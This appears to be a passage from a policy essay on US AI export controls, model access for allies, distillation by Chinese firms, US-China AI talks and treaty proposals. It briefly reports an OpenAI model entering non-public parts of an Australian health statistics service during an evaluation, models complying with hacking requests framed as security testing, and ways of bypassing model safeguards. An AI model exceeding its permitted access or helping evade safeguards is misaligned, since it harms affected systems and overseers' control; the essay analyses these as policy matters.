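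The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies were confused by this "trusted partner" programme. By October the administration had a framework for model releases but had not published it. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

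The second of those questions had already caused trouble with Britain. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said that Washington wanted to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

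The request became public while Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was promoting the institute at the United Nations, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan still argued that Britain must develop more of its own technology to have a say in how AI is used.

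The September request had a safety downside that the June order did not. The institute's testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around safeguards, and their findings help the developer protect its American customers too. An American review might have delayed this work by only a few weeks, but a tester's warning is most useful in the last weeks before a model's release.

When the European Union joined Pax Silica in late June, its top request was a guarantee of access to advanced American chips and models, but it got none, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. France had agreed to membership only after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls, for instance by restricting exports of ASML's machines. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands to copy those controls, so the Dutch now have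 good reason to want any further assurance in writing.

In June, G7 leaders also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to American models. Reiners says American controls on frontier models have only tightened since then.

### Learning from the answers

Even if Washington settled who may use a model, a rival could still train its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

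In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might need, so looking at one account at a time would reveal little. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. It published the totals but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who was behind each account.

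In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". That week the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify foreign companies that do this and punish them, including with sanctions. American security agencies later made a similar accusation, which China's commerce ministry rejected, arguing in part that many AI companies use distillation. The administration has so far not imposed sanctions.

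The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge of using false accounts to get around a ban. Sanctions would also be an awkward remedy, because they could cut a Chinese company off from American suppliers and customers without removing what its model had already learned.

How much a rival gains from distillation is uncertain. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, Kimi's weaker results in government cyber tests suggest that distillation passes on common skills more easily than rare and dangerous ones. Safeguards may help, because a rival can't train on answers that Claude refuses to give.

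To prevent distillation, a developer needs to know who its customers are and notice when many accounts act together. The June order prevented distillation of Fable 5 for almost three weeks, but only because nobody could use the model. Giving allies wider access would make distillation harder to prevent, because a Chinese company can open accounts through a reseller in an allied country.

### Using the months before others catch up

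Open-weight models limit what nonproliferation can achieve, even without distillation. They have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, so if Washington withholds a model in June, anyone may be able to download a comparable one by the end of the year.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET and a former member of OpenAI's board, generalizes from this pattern. The first developer to reach a new ability spends a lot of money and compute, but the cost then falls quickly, so more and more people can reach the same ability. If reaching it costs $100 million at first and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it costs about $1.2 million after four years. A government trying to stop the spread would then have to watch thousands of companies and universities instead of a handful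 of laboratories. Toner thinks such control would be unrealistic and authoritarian.

She would instead use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to almost everyone. During that time, governments and companies can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Project Glasswing applies this idea to computer security. Its members use a powerful model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a model as good.

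By this standard the June order was partly self-defeating. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, and American operators of critical infrastructure waited two weeks to get it back. If open models follow in four months, those two weeks were more than a tenth of the time defenders had to prepare. Foreign defenders lost more time. The White House's policy of securing American systems first has some logic, but American companies also depend on foreign banks, ports and software suppliers, which need time to prepare too.

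The case for delay is stronger where defences take longer to build. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, but a government may need new vaccine factories and better ventilation in public buildings to protect people from an engineered virus. If those defences took two years and open models caught up in six months, people would be exposed for 18 months. A rule that delayed open models by another year would cut that to six months. Without the rule, a single attack in that extra year could kill a great many people. Hendrycks and colleagues propose banning the publication of weights for models with expert virology skills because of this kind of danger.

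Toner's objection is persuasive against permanent control of ordinary AI abilities, and for most cyber risks her remedy is better than restricting access by nationality. It is less persuasive for a few biological abilities, where even a short delay could be worth a large sacrifice. But delay helps only if somebody uses the time and every developer near the frontier holds back. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so American licences alone could not produce that delay.

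A framework that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could help officials decide when to intervene. It would rate each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. If weaker models can do the same work, the technique in the June report would score low on the first criterion, and the framework would not have supported a worldwide shutdown.

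### Did it help Washington lead?

The June order probably hurt Washington's effort to lead other governments, though less than some Europeans feared. It showed that the United States could withdraw a frontier model within hours, which no other government outside China could do with the same effect. Such power can persuade an ally if it comes with a demand the ally can meet. Lutnick's letter contained no demand of any ally, so no government could have avoided the cutoff by cooperating, and none changed its export controls because of it.

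The damage to trust had limits. The EU joined Pax Silica within weeks of the shutdown, and Britain's institute kept working with American companies. Reiners thinks the fear of a "kill switch" is overblown, because the order was a hasty response to a reported security flaw and Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. He is probably right about the motive, but a European hospital choosing software has to plan for interruptions whatever their cause.

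Because of this fear, an American restriction meant to keep a capability from China could win customers for Chinese developers. Reiners warns that Europeans may turn to Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which are cheaper to run and which Washington cannot switch off. He adds that the EU and Canada are looking for ways to bargain together and reduce their dependence on American AI.

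Reiners proposes that Washington guarantee its allies access to American AI. A useful guarantee would have to bind the US government as well as the companies. It could promise notice before a restriction and exempt hospitals, banks and security institutes that both governments had vetted. Washington would want to keep the power to act immediately in an emergency, and allies could accept this if the power expired after a few days unless officials showed them the evidence. The letter of 26 June offers a partial model because it allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Washington would have to extend such a list to organisations in allied countries and publish the conditions for joining it.

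## Can the United States and China limit the spread of dangerous AI while competing?

A guarantee to allies would settle who may use American models, but it wouldn't affect the strong open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. Washington can't keep those from terrorists or criminals without Beijing's help. In 2026 the two governments began discussing such dangers again. By early December they had announced a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about accidents, and the US Treasury Secretary had described an agreement to keep humans in charge of military decisions. They have put much less into practice.

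### Why rivals might cooperate

Suppose AI models can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and an epidemic would cost each country 10. A country that stops its developers from publishing such models pays 1 in lost sales and influence. It gets nothing in return if the other country's developers publish theirs, because a terrorist needs only one model. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Beijing restricts | Beijing does not restrict |
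|---|---|---|
| **Washington restricts** | Both −1 | Washington −11, Beijing −10 |
| **Washington does not restrict** | Washington −10, Beijing −11 | Both −10 |

If Beijing restricts its developers, Washington loses 1 by doing the same and 10 by refusing, so it has no reason to cheat, and the same is true for Beijing. The Cold War superpowers had a harder problem, because each gained by arming an ally while the other held back. Here each government needs only good evidence that the other is restricting its developers, even if it distrusts the other about Taiwan, trade and everything else.

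Cooperation can still fail. If Washington expects Chinese companies to publish anyway, it is better off by 1 if it lets American companies publish too, and both countries then suffer the epidemic. Reassuring each government that the other will keep its companies from publishing therefore matters more than penalties.

An AI system that escaped its makers' control would be a similar danger if it could spread across borders. The two presidents already take this approach to nuclear weapons. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026).

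### When one side gains from the other's harm

The common interest is weaker in cyberspace. One example is ARTEX, a hacking program that a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026 for legal security testing. ARTEX turns a goal written in ordinary language into the technical commands for a break-in. It has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one from an outside provider. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) reports an FBI warning that hackers often choose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash series. These are cheap and capable, and tend to comply when a user claims to be testing security.

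The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open on the internet. In South Korea, attackers looking for money exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

Spies may also have used ARTEX. The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026) reports that American officials told the New York Times that hackers tied to China were probably behind recent intrusions into CIA and FBI systems. Dnews' *Χάκερ που συνδέονται με την Κίνα πιθανότατα πίσω από τις επιθέσεις* adds that the hackers apparently used ARTEX, that a Chinese engineer developed it, and that nobody has established how serious the breaches were. In its own warning, the FBI did not blame any government.

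If the officials are right, Beijing has mixed interests. Suppose criminals using ARTEX do China 3 units of harm, while Chinese spies gain 4 units of benefit from using it against the United States. China then has a net benefit of 1 unit if the tool spreads, and no reason to suppress it, whatever Washington does. Chinese spies could keep a private copy and let the police remove the public ones, but public copies make the spies' attacks harder to trace, because criminals using the same tool leave the same evidence. Washington faces a similar temptation, since American intelligence agencies have long kept some software flaws secret in order to exploit them.

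A virus is a better subject for an agreement because neither government could start an epidemic in the other's country without risking one in its own.

An agreement on hacking capabilities is also harder to check. To confirm that a Chinese company was right to release a model, an American inspector would have to test what the model could do. A thorough test of its hacking skills produces a list of working attacks, which neither government would want to show the other. Tests of virology skills expose fewer state secrets, although the model's answers are dangerous.

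### What the two governments have announced

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. In November 2024 the two leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance. Such a commitment is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because inspectors can't easily tell how much a general relies on software.

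The talks resumed under President Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

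Xi came to Washington a few days later. He described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). But the White House then announced that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would hold its next exchange by November, and had agreed to create an incident channel.

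China's foreign ministry confirmed the November exchange but called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House maintains that both leaders chose the term "super intelligence". The difference in wording is trivial, but it shows how little text the two sides have agreed on.

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight. China's public summary did not list these subjects. Bessent described the channel as one the governments were still establishing, and people briefed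 on the preparations told Reuters it was not yet operating, according to VOA. Senior officials were contacting each other directly instead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

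Xinhua does not mention this agreement, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. If Beijing accepts Bessent's account, the promise is much broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets may have no real influence over the decision.

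Trump ruled out broader agreements in a speech in Shenzhen on the same day as the meeting. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports. He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. His objection leaves room for arrangements between two governments, but little for an international agency with power over American companies. In September he urged Xi to join three-way arms control talks with Russia, so he is not against arms control in general.

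By early December the results looked like this:

| Subject | What leaders or officials announced | What exists in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans will control any decision to use them | A statement from 2024, with no checks |
| AI dialogue | Exchanges on risks and benefits, the next due by November | No separately announced November session |
| Incident channel | Prompt warnings about serious incidents | Not operating in mid-November |
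| Military AI | Humans will be involved in decisions, according to Bessent | No published text |

Neither government is known to have opened the channel since. The reports of Chinese hacking in early December don't show whether it would work, because Bessent described a way for a government to report accidents with its own country's models, and no government would use it to report its own spying. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but trade may take up most of that meeting because the tariff truce runs out on 10 January. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), expects both governments to prefer easier subjects such as farm exports.

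### How unofficial talks prepare agreements

Private meetings helped produce the 2024 nuclear statement. Diplomats call official negotiations Track One and meetings of scholars, retired officers and former officials Track Two. Universities or research institutes usually run the Track Two meetings. Participants don't speak for their governments, so they can suggest an idea without committing anyone to it and then report how the other side reacted.

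China broke off military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy at the White House, says American officials used Track Two meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what subjects, and then took those ideas into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, says the nuclear statement was possible only because of years of such talks. Both accounts appear in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*.

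Beran and Shanahan took part in the process and have reason to view it favorably, but the sequence of events supports their view. The nuclear statement was also easy to agree on, because neither government wanted a computer to start a nuclear war or had to give up a weapon.

Shanahan now hears Chinese participants say AI is too important not to discuss, even though they know China is behind in some areas. But American participants tend to worry about cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese participants tend to worry about the stability of their political system and China's ability to make its own hardware. Some participants say the Trump administration pays less attention to these meetings than earlier administrations did. If so, useful proposals may not reach anyone who can act on them.

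### What the incident channel still needs

The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or how each should respond to a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argues that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

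In an accident in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a similar model entered a Chinese ministry's network, its developer would have to notice and tell the American government. An official would then have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, and find the right person in Beijing before Chinese security officers found the intrusion themselves.

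Beijing would also have to believe the warning. A government caught spying could claim that a model had escaped, so Chinese officials would want proof, such as records of what the model did and the instructions it received. Those records might reveal how the model works or what it can do. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts to share, such as the time, the addresses the model used and the steps taken to stop it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details.

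A good communication channel between the United States and China would make war by misunderstanding less likely and give officials practice in talking to each other, but it would not stop dangerous AI from spreading. Limiting the spread would require each government to control what its companies build and publish.

### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield's paper on frontier AI regulation describes how such controls could work in many countries at once. Each government would require its own developers to assess the risks of their models and get approval before the largest training runs. Data centres would report how customers used their computing power. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that each country's rules met a common standard.

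Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as a counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not sell advanced chips to any country whose rules an agency had not certified. The agreement would bind governments, which would in turn bind chipmakers and AI developers. Officials would count chips and measure the computing power used to train AI.

The small number of chipmakers makes some cheating fairly easy to find. If a country has imported 100,000 advanced chips and its data centre operators report only 85,000, inspectors can ask where the other 15,000 are. They can also compare the electricity a data centre uses with the work its operator reports. Counting chips is less reliable in a country that makes its own, because inspectors would also need access to its factories. China, the main example, would have to let foreign inspectors monitor the industry it is building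 to escape American pressure.

The Secure Chips Agreement would also reverse part of American policy. Washington now bars sales of the best American chips to China because China is a rival, however well Beijing regulates its companies. Under Belfield's plan, China could buy them if it adopted certified rules. That would give Beijing a reason to accept inspection, but Washington would have to accept a stronger Chinese AI industry. If Beijing stayed out, the agreement would work much like the present export controls, with support from more countries.

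### A ban on larger training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has proposed a much stricter agreement. Aaron Scher and three MIRI colleagues published the proposal in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable general AI, but people could keep using existing models.

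The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American rule of January 2025. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. The coalition could safely ignore smaller clusters, because even 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

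Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, visit declared facilities and check how the chips were being used. They could also demand to inspect a suspicious site. Governments would use their intelligence agencies and protect whistleblowers. The draft also bans research that would make advanced AI easier to build, because better methods would let a smaller hidden cluster do more. It accepts that governments might have to use sanctions, sabotage or even force against a country that kept building.

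Inspectors would probably miss some hidden clusters of 1,000 H100s. At the same speed, a cluster that size would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. It would need roughly 1.25 megawatts, a twentieth of what Amazon's cluster of 20,000 draws, so a satellite would be unlikely to spot it. A thousand chips is also less than 1 percent of the 140,000 that CNAS thinks smugglers brought into China in a single year.

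But the low limit leaves room for error. The same 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. Reaching that total in six months would take about 16,000 H100s and 20 megawatts of power, which would be much harder to hide. The agreement could therefore tolerate some small violations as long as dangerous models still required large training runs, though every improvement in training methods would shrink that margin.

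The ban on research would be the hardest part to enforce, because many advances need only a few chips. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and monitor what they publish. Governments and universities would resist this, partly for good reasons.

### The case against arms control

Opponents can argue that any limit would constrain the United States more than China. Journalists, courts or employees could expose an American company that cheated, while the Chinese government could order a company to cheat and keep it secret. This is a serious problem for a limit that depends on honest reports. It matters less for a limit on chips, because American and allied companies still make most advanced chips and Washington can track where they go. That advantage will shrink as Huawei makes more of them.

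Another objection is that a country that violated the agreement might win before anyone could respond, if its secret project produced an AI that quickly improved itself. Supporters can answer that the other country would still have its own chips and researchers, so it could resume work within days of discovering the violation. That would be enough if the violator progressed slowly, but not if the project stayed hidden until it succeeded. The objection is therefore strongest for those who expect very rapid self-improvement, though they also have the most reason to fear a race without an agreement.

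Arms control would also mean giving up a great deal. A limit of 10^24 operations would stop work on new general models that might help in medicine and science, and would destroy much of the value that investors see in AI companies. MIRI accepts this because it thinks the alternative could kill everyone. Someone who puts that danger at 1 percent would give the lost benefits more weight. Belfield's scheme gives up less because it lets approved companies keep building larger models, but that also means it would not prevent a race between approved countries.

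The political objection is hard to answer at present. Trump rejects global rules, Congress has not passed national ones, and the two governments haven't even opened a channel for AI incidents. MIRI itself says the political will for its proposed agreement does not yet exist. A serious accident could change that quickly, and officials would then have little time to design an inspection system. This is a good reason to work out inspection methods now, even if nobody expects to sign a treaty soon.

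These objections count mainly against limits on training, where a country that cheated could get ahead. Anyone who gives them full weight may agree with the title of Dodge and Hochberg's July 2026 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, but the objections count much less against a warning channel or a shared refusal to publish models with expert virology skills. A country that broke its promise not to publish such models would gain some sales and expose its own people to an epidemic.

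### Do the chip controls help or hinder the talks?

Anthropic expects Beijing to bargain more readily when it is further behind. Bessent seemed to share this view in May, when he said he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were leading the race (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He expected the United States to set the standards and then "roll those out to the world". But Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that more restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Neither explanation is strong evidence, because each side attributes the talks to the other's weakness.

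The US Commerce Department restricted remote access to American chips three days before the November meeting in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI safety. The controls have evidently not removed Beijing's reasons to talk. But they have not won much from China either, because nothing announced so far requires a Chinese company to withhold a model or admit an inspector.

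Washington could bargain with the controls only if it were willing to relax them, and it kept them out of the September talks. Beijing has already refused large-scale imports of Nvidia's H200, so offering more H200s would gain little. Blackwell chips or better lithography machines might gain more, but Congress is moving to forbid those sales. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, no president could offer Blackwells for at least 18 months.

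Beijing also can't tell what would satisfy Washington. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could comfortably slow down, and none had a clear answer. If the United States will always want a bigger lead, Chinese leaders have no reason to think restraint would ever get the controls lifted. It would help if Washington stated a condition, such as offering to license better chips for Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors and proved they were not training models above an agreed size. Beijing might refuse, since it wants to depend less on American chips, but a refusal would at least show how much it valued the chips compared with its secrets.

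Washington needs to offer to loosen its chip controls only for agreements that limit how fast China advances in AI. China would gain from keeping a virus-making model off the internet even if it never received another American chip. The two governments could therefore negotiate on that danger now and leave the chip controls as they are.
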